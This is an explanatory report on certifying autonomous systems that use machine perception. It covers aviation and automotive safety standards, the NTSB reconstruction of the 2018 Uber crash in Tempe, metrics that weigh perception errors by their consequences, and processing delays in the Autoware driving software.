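# Certifying autonomous systems that rely on large-scale machine perception

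## What certification asks for and what a perception system does

Autonomous vehicles, aircraft and trains steer, brake and land based on what software infers from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The perception system consists of the sensors, learned networks and tracking software that turn raw data into an estimate of the surroundings. Certification is a formal decision by an authority or assessor, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Assurance is the evidence and argument that justify confidence in the system's safety.

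Engineers developed certification around software that people code by hand from written requirements. The networks in a modern perception system learn their behaviour from large collections of labelled images and laser scans, so much of the usual evidence does not apply to them. Even when a detector performs very well, its makers may have no accepted way to show how rarely it fails or under what conditions that failure rate holds.

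### From a hazard to a line of code

To certify an aircraft system, engineers start by listing the ways a function can fail, judging the harm each failure would do, and giving each a tolerable rate. The US rule for large aeroplanes, 14 CFR 25.1309 (reproduced by CustomsMobile), requires catastrophic failure conditions to be "extremely improbable" and forbids any that a single failure could cause. Less severe conditions have looser limits, "extremely remote" for hazardous ones and "remote" for major ones. The FAA's guidance on the rule, *AC 25.1309-1B*, covers how to convert these terms into average probabilities per flight hour.

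The customary limit for a catastrophic failure is one in a billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. The International Federation of Airworthiness derives it from an objective of less than one accident in 10 million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour, for all of an aircraft's systems together. It assumes, as a rough guess, that a typical large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, so each is allowed a hundredth of the total. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so engineers can't confirm that a system meets the limit by flying one aircraft. Instead, they calculate the system's failure rate from the known failure rates of pumps, sensors, processors and wiring.

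Software does not fail at random the way a pump does. A faulty program gives the same wrong answer whenever the same inputs and internal state recur, so DO-178C, the airborne software standard that RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe publish jointly, assigns no failure probability to software. It has five levels, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic down to E for software with no effect on safety, and the higher levels require more evidence. EASA, the European regulator, recognises the standard in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, which describes the standard's guidance as objectives, activities that satisfy them, and descriptions of the evidence.

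Much of that evidence consists of links between requirements and code. Rapita Systems, a supplier of testing tools, describes a chain that runs from each system requirement to high-level software requirements, then to low-level requirements, and then to source code. Every piece of code must also trace back to a requirement. For example, if a warning has to sound when an aircraft descends through 500 feet with its wheels up, a low-level requirement names the two inputs, the comparison and the time allowed. A few lines of code make the comparison, and testers feed in altitudes just above, at and just below 500 feet. They then check which parts of the code those tests exercised, a step that Mobility Engineering's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* describes as structural coverage analysis. If no test reached a piece of code, either a test or a requirement is missing,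 or the code performs a function that isn't needed.

Car makers work in a similar way under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. They rate each hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often a vehicle is in a situation where the hazard matters, and how well the driver could still keep control. The last rating loses most of its meaning for a vehicle with no driver. Together the ratings give an automotive safety integrity level, from A to D, which governs the tolerable rate of random hardware failures and the rigour of the software work. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) places ISO 26262 among the practices that deal with malfunctions, and addresses a risk the standard does not cover, which is that perception can perform inadequately when nothing is broken. For example, a detector can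 miss a child at dusk even though every chip works and the code does what its programmers intended.

### From a scene to an estimate

Data reach a vehicle's planning software through several stages, and each stage can add or remove errors. A camera produces a grid of colour values many times a second, lidar produces a three-dimensional cloud of points, and radar produces distances and speeds. How much of the scene these data capture depends on the scene as well as the sensor, because distance, darkness, clutter and obstructions such as a parked van all reduce it.

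A detection network then converts each image or point cloud into a list of candidate objects. A typical entry has a box around the object, a class such as "pedestrian" or "car", and a score between 0 and 1. Software discards entries that score below a threshold the developers chose. Lowering the threshold means the system misses fewer real objects but reports more that don't exist, so developers trade one kind of error against the other when they set it.

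In many designs, the next step is fusion, which matches the camera's box to the lidar points and radar return from the same place and merges them into one object with a position, size and speed. Tracking links that object to the ones from earlier moments, smooths its position, estimates where it is heading, and can keep it on the list of objects when the detector misses it for a few frames. In a design of this kind, the planner receives that list and no other sensor data about the road.

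A perception error is a difference between that estimate and the true state of the world. The simplest kind is a missed object. The opposite is a false object. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report by specialists in verification and robotics, gives the example of a system that detects a person pictured on the side of a moving bus and infers that a pedestrian is crossing. An object can also be on the list with the wrong class. The report compares mistaking a give-way sign for a stop sign, which makes the vehicle halt unnecessarily, with mistaking it for a 30 mph limit, which is far more serious. The class can also be right but the position wrong, because the box is too small or sits a metre to the left.

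The last kind is easy to overlook because the estimate is correct but late. A car at 50 km/h covers almost 14 metres in a second, so an estimate that is 0.2 seconds old puts a stationary obstacle nearly 3 metres further away than it is. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), the report of an earlier series of workshops, counts the delay of the whole cycle of sensing, interpreting and acting among the strict requirements on an autonomous system.

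### Where the two collide

The chain of links in DO-178C starts from a written requirement, and it is hard to say what that requirement would be for perception. Czarnecki and Salay define a pedestrian as a person within a road who is neither a vehicle occupant nor a rider. People can use this definition, despite borderline cases such as someone halfway out of a taxi, but a software specification would also need to cover how to get from colour values to "person". Developers use learned networks largely because nobody can write down what all pedestrians look like, in any clothing or posture, from behind, in rain or half hidden by a hedge.

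A set of examples takes the place of the specification. People label pedestrians in many thousands of images, and training adjusts the network until its output agrees with the labels. The vagueness of the concept then affects the data. According to Czarnecki and Salay, an ambiguous definition leaves developers unsure which situations to collect and makes labellers more likely to disagree. They suggest measuring the disagreement, which would give at least a rough measure of the vagueness. A deeper problem is that a dataset cannot serve as its own standard. If the labelled examples are the requirement, no one can call them incomplete without appealing to some further idea of what they should contain.

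Deriving component requirements from a system's failure rate is also difficult. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari et al., 2024) gives a sample requirement of fewer than one accident per million hours of driving in daylight on major highways. For a conventional system, engineers would split that into reliability figures for the sensors, actuators and control system. Suppose they try this with a detector that processes ten images a second and gets 99.9 per cent of them right. It handles 36,000 images an hour, so it makes 36 errors. Most do no harm, because tracking makes up for a single missed frame or the object was nowhere near the vehicle's path. But errors also come in runs, because an image that the network gets wrong closely resembles the next one. Converting accuracy per image into accidents per hour therefore requires knowing a good deal more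 about which errors occur together and what the vehicle is doing at the time.

Traceability fails because a neural network's behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers set in training, and not from its code. The code is short and mostly multiplies and adds numbers, so a reviewer can trace it to a requirement to do that arithmetic. A large network has many millions of weights, however, and Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer observe in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that people cannot interpret them, which limits any direct link between a requirement and its implementation. Structural coverage fails too, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. A single test case, such as a photograph of an empty car park, can therefore reach 100 per cent coverage. In ordinary avionics, reaching full coverage takes a great many tests and often turns up real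 omissions.

That leaves testing the inputs themselves. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) concerns an aircraft that taxis by camera, with colour images of 360 by 200 pixels, tiny by the standards of a telephone. Each has 72,000 pixels with three colour channels of 8 bits, which makes

360 × 200 × 3 × 8 = 1,728,000 bits,

and so 2^1,728,000 possible images. Written out in decimal, that number has about 520,000 digits. Even a black-and-white picture of a handwritten digit is out of reach: *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation* (2026) counts 256^784 possible inputs for a picture of 784 pixels.

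A large number of possible inputs does not by itself make a system untestable. A conventional program that reads two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, and nobody tests them all. Testers manage because the requirements sort the inputs into groups that the program should treat alike. For the landing-gear warning, the groups are altitudes above and below 500 feet, and a handful of tests near the boundary represents the rest. Images have no such groups. The great majority of the 2^1,728,000 possible images are coloured noise that no camera would produce. Excluding them would help in principle, but nobody can specify exactly which images remain or say which of those a network will treat alike. A change in a few pixel values that a person would not notice can alter the output.

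Researchers get round this by making the input smaller. The handwriting study merges each block of 7 by 7 pixels into one that can only be black or white, which leaves 2^16, or 65,536, possible inputs. The taxiing study shrinks its images to 8 by 16 grey values and uses a network with 32 hidden units, partly to make verification faster. Both reductions are reasonable, but a result about 128 grey values applies to the runway only if the smaller image keeps whatever mattered in the full one. Topcu and colleagues concluded in 2020 that verification of neural perception would have to be statistical. Tools that prove properties of individual networks have since improved, but Farrell and colleagues say that getting from such proofs to a guarantee about a whole system is still an open problem.

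### Operating conditions and two kinds of uncertainty

If no one can test every image, one response is to restrict the system to an operational design domain (ODD), the set of places, weather, speeds and other conditions in which it is designed to work. Leahy and colleagues take the definition from SAE J3016, the standard vocabulary of driving automation, which mentions environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. An ODD might cover only divided motorways in daylight, without snow, at speeds below 100 km/h. Farrell and colleagues say that many deployed systems are reliable only within such limits, and they regard the restriction as a deliberate and often proper engineering choice.

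Developers use an operational design domain (ODD) to shorten the list of hazards and decide where to collect data. The ODD does not define which images the network may receive, because it describes conditions such as weather and roads rather than pixels. "Daylight", for example, includes a low sun on wet asphalt. The vehicle also needs a way to detect that it has left its ODD. Leahy and colleagues separate two situations that the vehicle may be unable to distinguish: the system has left its operating envelope, or the system's model does not represent that envelope properly.

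That second situation is a matter of ignorance rather than chance. Statisticians call uncertainty due to chance aleatory. Two photographs of a motionless scene differ slightly because of sensor noise, for example, and a pedestrian at the edge of detection range may appear in one frame but not the next. Repeating the observation measures this uncertainty, but better knowledge of the system does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty is due to limited knowledge. The training images may have contained hardly anyone with an umbrella, or the town may have since put up a kind of bollard that did not exist when the developers collected their data (both examples are adapted from the report by Farrell and colleagues). Such a difference between the data used to develop a system and the data it receives in use is called distribution shift. Repeating the old tests will never reveal it, and although the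 right new data would, someone has to think of collecting them first. Leahy and colleagues single out these "unknown unknowns" as a major obstacle to verification.

Czarnecki and Salay trace perceptual uncertainty to seven sources, few of them random. The concept may be vague, the situations in the training and test data may cover the ODD poorly, the scene may hide the object, the sensor may have too little range or resolution, and the labellers may err. What the model has learned is also uncertain, and operation may differ from development, for instance because a camera is mounted slightly crooked. They follow the practice of measurement laboratories, where an international guide requires staff to identify and assess every source of uncertainty, systematic or random, and to acknowledge that some doubt remains even after a correction. On this view, accuracy on a test set is one observation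 among several, and how far to trust it depends on how well the test set resembles conditions on the road.

Aviation's 10⁻⁹ figure was developed for random failures, and it suits parts whose failure rates have been measured. A similar figure for perception holds only if the system encounters images like those in the test. Engineers can still give an error bound, a limit on the size or frequency of perception errors that is valid under stated assumptions. The uncertainty is then about whether those assumptions hold, so an assessor has to examine them as carefully as the number.

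### The gap as the field describes it

Aviation documented the mismatch early. SAE International and EUROCAE, whose standards underlie much of aircraft certification, set up a joint committee on artificial intelligence in 2019. In April 2021 the committee issued a statement of concerns, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), also known as AIR6988. It assesses whether existing standards for aerospace software, hardware and systems are compatible with machine learning. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics supplier, report its conclusion that the traditional methods are not sufficient on their own.

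Some of its concerns are the ones above about requirements held in data and weights, where nobody can trace them. Another is that gaps in the training data can produce unintended behaviour that conventional verification is poor at finding. Designers and users may also be unable to interpret what a system did, which makes it harder to win an assessor's acceptance. And a learned component produces probabilities, while the conventional equipment around it expects definite values, so the interface between them has to handle the uncertainty. The committee's later slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), contrast a design that humans make for humans, with source code traceable to functional requirements, with a low-level design that a machine develops. Industry and the authorities both sit on this committee, so the finding that the existing standards don't fit comes from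 people who would gladly have used them. The committee's replacement guidance was still unpublished in June 2026, when ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views of AI-based tooling* (2026) listed it for the end of the year.

The 2024 grand challenges paper, written by members of a working group of the IEEE, the engineers' professional association, identifies a different difficulty. It deliberately leaves the verification of AI aside as a separate subject, but still finds that requirements are missing. People expect "reasonable" behaviour of a human driver, and no one knows how to specify that for a machine that will encounter bystanders and regulators as well as its users. A rule such as stopping ten feet from any pedestrian one sees involves separate components for perceiving, deciding and executing, each with its own terms. Verifying one component may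 be feasible, but the paper calls carrying the result across to the next "non-trivial". It also calls for equivalents of code coverage and complexity measures for the models that autonomous software relies on, and for methods of choosing a fallback when the desired behaviour is no longer possible. For example, a monitor can detect that the brakes have weakened, but cannot alone determine whether the vehicle should brake earlier, avoid certain roads or stop for good.

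If they are right, a perfectly transparent network would not close the gap, because much of it comes from the openness of the environment. The aviation committee's list and the IEEE group's list are compatible, and perception is on both.

By June 2026 the description had become more specific but little more optimistic. The report by Farrell and colleagues records the discussions of 30 participants at a workshop in June 2024, so it offers expert judgements, some of them two years old, rather than measurements. According to the report, existing specification languages do not capture what it would mean for a perception component, or a whole computer vision pipeline, to be correct. Farrell and colleagues suggest building new languages from logics of space, time and probability, so that engineers could state formally that a component will sometimes be wrong and how often, at least on data like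 those it learned from. Performance figures come only from the data that developers happened to have, with no guarantee that these represent the world. Farrell and colleagues also object to treating uncertainty as purely statistical, since an error's importance depends on what the vehicle does next.

In 2020, Topcu and colleagues wrote that it was unclear even how to establish the specifications against which an authority should certify an autonomous system. Six years later, that question is still open. Farrell and colleagues estimate that languages for specifying what each component assumes and guarantees are 10 to 20 years away, and that broad regulatory acceptance is more than 20 years away. Vehicles with learned perception are already on public roads, so their makers have to argue for their safety with existing methods.

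## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe and what counts as a dangerous perception error

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had added its own automated driving system. It was driving itself at about 45 mph, and one employee sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses the system's data to reconstruct what it perceived and decided. The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet (107 metres) away, and the system kept tracking her until the crash.

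### The last six seconds

NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a supporting document from the investigation, explains that Uber's software predicted an object's path from its tracking history and its goal, which depended on the object's class. The software normally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. An object of class "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no goal either, but the software could predict their path from their speed as long as it kept classifying them as pedestrians. Whenever the software changed an object's class, it ignored the object's tracking history and started again from its current position.

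| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar, as in all later rows) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
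| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its path |

She was walking steadily across the road, but no prediction before the last row put her in the car's path. Two or three seconds of positions would have shown her sideways movement, but the system discarded her earlier positions each time it changed her class. When a class did persist briefly, the system used the goal associated with that class and predicted that she would move along the lane with the traffic. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her to the right, which would have worked only if she had been standing still. By 1.2 seconds before impact, that plan was no longer possible, and the system recognised an emergency.

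The recorded speeds put the car about 22 metres from the point of impact at that moment, travelling at 19.3 metres per second. Stopping in that distance takes a deceleration of

v² / 2d = 19.3² / (2 × 22.2) ≈ 8.4 m/s².

Police tests showed that the car could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road, so it could barely have stopped in time if full braking had begun at once. But Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s², and when avoiding a collision required more than that, the software suppressed braking for one second. The delay was meant to let the software check that the hazard was real or let the operator take over, but the software did not alert her when the delay began. When it ended, the car had about 3.5 metres left, and stopping would have required more than 45 m/s², which no road car can achieve. The software was also designed not to brake hard just to soften a crash it could no longer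 prevent, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

Uber told investigators that it had introduced the delay because false alarms could make the car manoeuvre violently for no reason. The delay also weakened the car's response to a real object.

### The operator and the company

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road, not perception, as the probable cause. It attributed that failure to her phone, which distracted her throughout the trip. The phone was streaming a television show, and she spent 34 per cent of the driving time looking down towards it. She looked down again about 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before. An attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see the woman and begin to respond.

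The investigators also held Uber's safety management responsible. The group had no safety division and no formal safety plan. About five months before the crash, it cut the number of operators per car from two to one, and supervisors rarely reviewed the video recordings of operators. The NTSB found that Uber had not prepared for automation complacency, people's tendency to stop watching a machine that seldom fails. This tendency grows as the system improves, because the operator has less to do. The NTSB also listed the woman's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors.

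Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors in the simulation, but the standard car also either stopped in time or slowed considerably in a closed-course test by Thatcham Research in Britain, which used a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle.

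Pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks were a known hazard. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators said they routinely met people crossing this way, and the company used moving dummies to train operators for it. Yet the software had no goal that corresponded to crossing the road outside a crosswalk. Anyone on the test team could have written down the missing requirement that the software account for such crossings.

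### Detected, but of no use to the planner

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changed, allow for people crossing anywhere, and brake without the one-second delay. Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through a version from September 2018. According to the NTSB, Uber reported that this version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. Because several things changed at once, this result doesn't separate the effect of better classification from that of keeping the history.

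*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) comes closer to separating the two. The study uses a simulation of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, and replaces its perception system with a model that gives the planner the true objects plus errors of a chosen kind. In one test, a pedestrian crosses the road. The model reports the pedestrian correctly in every frame, so it would get a perfect score if evaluated image by image. But it sometimes loses the link to the previous frame, and the planner may then treat the pedestrian as a new obstacle. As the probability of losing the link approached one half, Apollo could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed, so it did not predict the crossing and did not brake.

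In other tests, Apollo followed a car towards a red light while the model dropped that car from the object list for random periods. Raising the detection rate above about 75 per cent did not reduce collisions further. The length of the gaps mattered much more, and Apollo could avoid a collision even with a low detection rate if every gap was short. Frequent brief losses had been disastrous with the crossing pedestrian but did little harm here, probably because the car ahead was always in Apollo's path and the planner did not need to predict where it was going. Piazzoni and colleagues made up their errors by hand and tested only one planner, so the study explains how such failures happen but does not estimate how often they occur in real cars.

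### From errors per image to errors per hour

At 10 images a second, a detector that gets 1 in 10,000 wrong makes 3.6 errors an hour on average. Tracking can usually compensate for isolated errors. But a detector that works perfectly for ten hours and then fails on 36 images in a row has the same average error rate, and a car at 50 km/h travels 50 metres during those failures.

Suppose a perception system gets 1 in 10,000 images wrong. If errors are independent, the chance that an error is followed by nine more is 0.0001⁹, so runs of errors lasting a second or longer occur about 3.6 × 10⁻³⁶ times an hour, which is effectively never. If the image after a wrong one is instead wrong with probability 0.9, while the overall error rate stays the same, runs last ten images on average and begin 0.36 times an hour. The share that reach ten images is 0.9⁹, or 39 per cent, so runs of a second or more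 occur about once every seven hours of driving, and runs of three seconds or more about once every 59 hours. A test set of unrelated photographs can measure the overall error rate very precisely, but it can't measure how likely one error is to follow another.

That second probability depends on what causes the errors. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) considers a car waiting to turn left that misjudges an oncoming vehicle's position, and therefore its speed. It argues that each error can be treated as independent of the last if rain or snow disturbs the measurements, whereas an error caused by the way the oncoming car's surface reflects will recur in every frame, since the surface doesn't change. An assessor therefore needs a different conversion from frames to runs for each condition.

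Their larger proposal is to define a hazard as a driving situation together with a sequence of misperceptions that would cause a crash in it. The limit on crashes from each hazard is then a product of three limits:

how often the situation occurs × how often the sequence occurs in it × how often the two together end in a crash.

Adding these up, with an allowance for hazards nobody listed, gives a limit for the whole perception task. This limit is the missing step between a claim about crashes per million miles and a claim about the percentage of traffic lights a detector finds. It also changes which errors developers count, because a missed vehicle within 20 metres may belong to a dangerous sequence, while one far away may not matter. Finding these sequences is difficult because it requires analysis or simulation of how the particular vehicle behaves when its perception is wrong.

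### Weighing errors by their consequences

Metrics that weight errors by consequence try to do some of this work without running the whole vehicle. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, convert each error into the braking it would demand. If the car travels at speed v towards an object with speed u at distance R, and takes a time t to react, the gap shrinks by (v − u)t before braking begins. Matching the object's speed in the remaining space requires a deceleration of

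a = (v − u)² / 2(R − (v − u)t).

For a false object, the False Speed Reduction (FSR) is the average of this deceleration multiplied by the error's duration, which gives the speed the car would lose for no reason. For a missed object, the Maximum Deceleration Rate (MDR) is the highest deceleration required at any moment during the miss, capped at 10 m/s². The formula for misses also accounts for the object's own acceleration. A third metric measures the sideways acceleration needed to steer clear.

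The Tempe figures show how MDR rises as impact approaches. If the system had missed the woman altogether, the braking required, with the 0.3-second reaction time that Kaul and colleagues assume, would have been about 2.9 m/s² at 3.9 seconds before impact, 4.7 at 2.5 seconds and 11.4 at 1.2 seconds. It would have passed their threshold for a critical miss, 4 m/s², while there was still plenty of time to stop, and ended above the cap.

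The metric counts an object as found if a detection lies within 2 metres of it in the same frame. If the detection must also have the correct class, the metric would have recorded a missed pedestrian for 5.6 seconds; otherwise it would have recorded no miss, because the system did detect the woman.

Kaul and colleagues applied the metrics to three detection and tracking pipelines on two public driving datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2. Between 65 and 93 per cent of errors fell below their chosen thresholds. The weighting also changed which pipeline looked better. On nuScenes, CenterPoint reported more false cars than AB3DMOT (40,172 against 36,239), but its false cars were less persistent and had a lower total FSR (39,955 m/s against 60,242 m/s). The order reversed on Argoverse 2, so the results don't show which pipeline is better in general.

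The number of dangerous misses is much less certain than the ranking makes it look. Before scoring an error, the method checks whether the car and the object could collide at all within five seconds, using generous limits on how each might accelerate and ignoring lanes and maps. About 90 per cent of the critical missed cars on nuScenes were outside the car's path, and half were more than 20 metres to the side. When Kaul and colleagues used a stricter check that follows a single predicted path for each vehicle, the number of critical misses on nuScenes fell from 2,946 to 47. The stricter check can overlook collisions that a later manoeuvre would cause, so the true figure may lie anywhere between the two. Kaul and colleagues recommend using the scores to find failures worth examining, but say the scores are not suitable for safety certification.

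EPSM, a metric that Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, propose, scores objects and lanes together on a scale from 0 (dangerous) to 1 (safe). It gives each object a criticality, based mainly on the time to a collision or near miss, and a severity, which comes from statistical models of injuries in real accidents. The formula for criticality is

1 / (1 + e^(3(T − 2.5))),

where T is the time to collision in seconds. It is close to 1 at one second and close to 0 at four. The object score falls with criticality times severity, and the worst object counts sixteen times as much as an ordinary one, so that many good detections cannot hide one terrible miss. The lane score depends on how far ahead the system detects the lane, how far the detected lane deviates from the real one, and whether the deviation leads into oncoming traffic.

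EPSM gives more weight to the worse of the object and lane scores. An object score of 0.04 and a perfect lane score give 0.16, where a plain average would give 0.52. A final adjustment covers cases where one error affects the other. A missed car in the next lane matters little if the vehicle has located its own lane correctly, but the score drops if the vehicle has misplaced its lane and the missed car is in the way.

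Gamerdinger and colleagues compare the safety metric EPSM with the F1 score, a standard measure that combines the share of reported objects that are real with the share of real objects that the detector reports. In one scenario, the system never detects a car approaching an intersection from the left. Over 28 frames, EPSM's object score falls from 0.74 to 0.04 as the collision nears, while F1 stays between 0.76 and 0.93. Across 159 accident scenarios, the mean F1 for objects was 0.974 and the mean combined safety score was 0.552. These means aren't directly comparable because the safety score also covers lanes. The detections came from a statistical model of a sensor, and every scenario included a collision by design, so the results show that the scores can diverge, but not how often they would on ordinary roads.

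EPSM might not have caught the Tempe failure. Gamerdinger and colleagues left tracking out of the object score because tracking results correlate strongly with detection results. That is reasonable on average, but in Tempe the system kept detecting the pedestrian but lost her tracking history. The crossing test by Piazzoni and colleagues is the extreme case, in which detection is perfect and the planner still doesn't brake.

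Both metrics also rest on assumptions about how the vehicle reacts. Kaul's team assumes steady braking after a delay of 0.3 seconds from sensor to brakes, though the actual delay depends on the driving computer. Uber's car waited a full second and then did not brake hard. With no delay, the required deceleration at 1.2 seconds would have been 8.4 m/s², just within the tyres' limit, instead of 11.4 m/s², which exceeded it. FSR instead adds up braking without accounting for the car slowing down. The worst false object on nuScenes scored 200 m/s, equivalent to an impossible speed loss of 720 km/h.

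The harm a false object causes also depends on the road. In *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), a study of lane-following on German motorways, false alarms had noticeable consequences only if they lasted more than a second and caused persistent emergency braking. On that evidence, Uber's one-second delay protected mainly against the milder kind of error, though motorway results are a poor guide to city streets at night.

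The alternative is to analyse perception and control together as a closed loop, as researchers have done for a Boeing taxiing system. A perception score alone can miss a fault in the planner. In a test by Piazzoni and colleagues with a pedestrian standing in the middle of the road, Apollo failed even with perfect perception.

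## A driving computer and the burden of data, computation and communication

The braking metric of Kaul and colleagues allowed 0.3 seconds between the sensor and the brakes. A full-size test vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system, needed longer than that just to reach a decision. In ten-minute runs reported in *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems* (He and Shi, 2025), an average of 522 milliseconds (ms) passed between the release of a sensor's data and the driving decision based on them.

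### From sensor to brake command

Autoware runs on ROS 2, a robotics framework in which separate programs, called nodes, exchange messages on named topics. *ipc_shared_ptr* (Ishikawa-Aso, Yano and colleagues, 2026) counts 223 nodes and 227 topics in Autoware 1.7.1. Lidar sets the rate for most of them, producing ten sweeps a second of several megabytes each.

He and Shi's vehicle had a 64-beam lidar, which produced 115,200 points per sweep, and seven cameras of 1920 by 1200 pixels running at 42 to 120 frames a second. At three bytes per pixel, even the slowest setting produces

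1920 × 1200 × 24 × 42 ≈ 2.3 billion bits per second

per camera, or about 16 gigabits per second for all seven. Other vehicles produce less. Schafhalter, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *TURBO*, put the total for an autonomous vehicle at over 8 gigabits per second, with 0.48 to 1.8 from each camera. A 64-beam lidar adds 277 megabits per second, according to *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks* (2025).

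*Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yano and Azumi, 2026) describes how these data move through a typical Autoware configuration. After preprocessing, the lidar points enter two parallel chains. Localisation matches the points to a map to find the vehicle's position, with a deadline of 20 ms. Perception combines the points with camera images on a graphics processor (GPU), then detects and tracks objects, on a timer that fires every 100 ms. Planning uses both results to choose a path, and control turns the path into steering and braking commands on a 30 ms timer. A result that arrives just after a timer has fired waits almost a full period for the next one, even if every program is running at normal speed.

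He and Shi's measurements break the delay down by stage:

| Stage | Mean (ms) | Of which passing messages (ms) | 99th percentile (ms) | Maximum (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing | 91 | 76 | 158 | 250 |
| Localisation | 31 | 12 | 91 | 260 |
| Perception | 281 | 169 | 521 | – |
| Planning | 119 | 112 | 267 | 392 |
| Total | 522 | 369 | 1,037 | 1,418 |

At 30 metres a second (108 km/h), the vehicle travels 15.7 metres during the mean delay, 31.1 metres during the 99th percentile delay and 42.5 metres during the maximum. These distances exclude how far it travels while the sensor captures the scene and while the brakes respond. With a lidar that sweeps ten times a second, the vehicle travels 3 metres after the lidar records the oldest points in a sweep and before the measured delay begins.

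The total in each column is the sum of the four stages, which is correct for means but generally not for percentiles. The 99th-percentile total of 1,037 ms is the delay if all four stages had a one-in-a-hundred slow moment on the same frame. If the stages slow down at different times, the true 99th percentile is lower. He and Shi also add the standard deviations, which gives 123 ms, whereas independent stages would give about 64 ms. The higher figures are closer to the truth if a crowded street slows every stage at once. He and Shi also report a perception maximum that is below the 99th percentile for perception, so one of those two figures must be wrong. The maximum total of 1,418 ms includes that doubtful perception maximum.

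The means are more reliable, and message passing accounted for over two-thirds of the mean delay. Nodes convert data into a standard format, copy them and convert them back, which is slow for large images and point clouds. In place of this, He and Shi used a block of shared memory that nodes read directly. Doing this for localisation alone raised its output from 7.5 to 9.5 positions a second. They estimate that doing it throughout would cut the mean delay to 290 ms. The vehicle ran a March 2024 release of Autoware, and a commercial robotaxi may well be faster.

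### Why the longest delay is hard to prove

A safety argument about braking needs the longest delay, or at least a limit that the delay very rarely exceeds. The longest time a program can take on given hardware, over all inputs and starting conditions, is called its worst-case execution time. For a small program on a simple processor, engineers can calculate it by finding the longest path through the code and adding up the time its instructions take. Yano and Azumi explain that this works poorly for a driving computer because its programs share processor cores, memory and GPU time, so how long one takes depends on what the others are doing. Running time also depends on the scene, since more objects or denser point clouds take longer to process.

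The amount of computation can depend on the data, as it does, for example, in scan matching, the method Autoware uses for localisation. Scan matching shifts and rotates the lidar points until they fit the map, and some scenes take many more attempts than others. In *Efficient Autonomous Navigation of a Quadruped Robot in Underground Mines* (2026), scan matching took a median of 100 ms but occasionally 1.1 seconds. The robot kept walking normally because its controller didn't wait for the result.

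GPUs add their own variation in timing. *RTGPU* (2025) lists uninterruptible data transfers between the main processor and the GPU as one source, and contention for caches and buses as another. *DARIS* (2025) notes that running one network at a time makes timing predictable but wastes much of the GPU's capacity, while sharing the GPU makes worst-case estimates overly conservative.

The main processor can also delay the GPU. In *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems*, Sinha, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) ran an image classifier 50,000 times while other programs kept the computer busy, though the program that launched the classifier had a processor core to itself. The median run took 0.83 ms, but one took 97.99 ms, almost 120 times as long. The team, from the chipmaker NVIDIA, then moved the whole loop onto the GPU so the main processor no longer had to start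 each run. This removed such stalls, and in a separate camera-to-display test it cut the variation in software processing time from 1.70 ms to 0.01 ms. Programs sharing the GPU still interfered with one another through its caches and memory.

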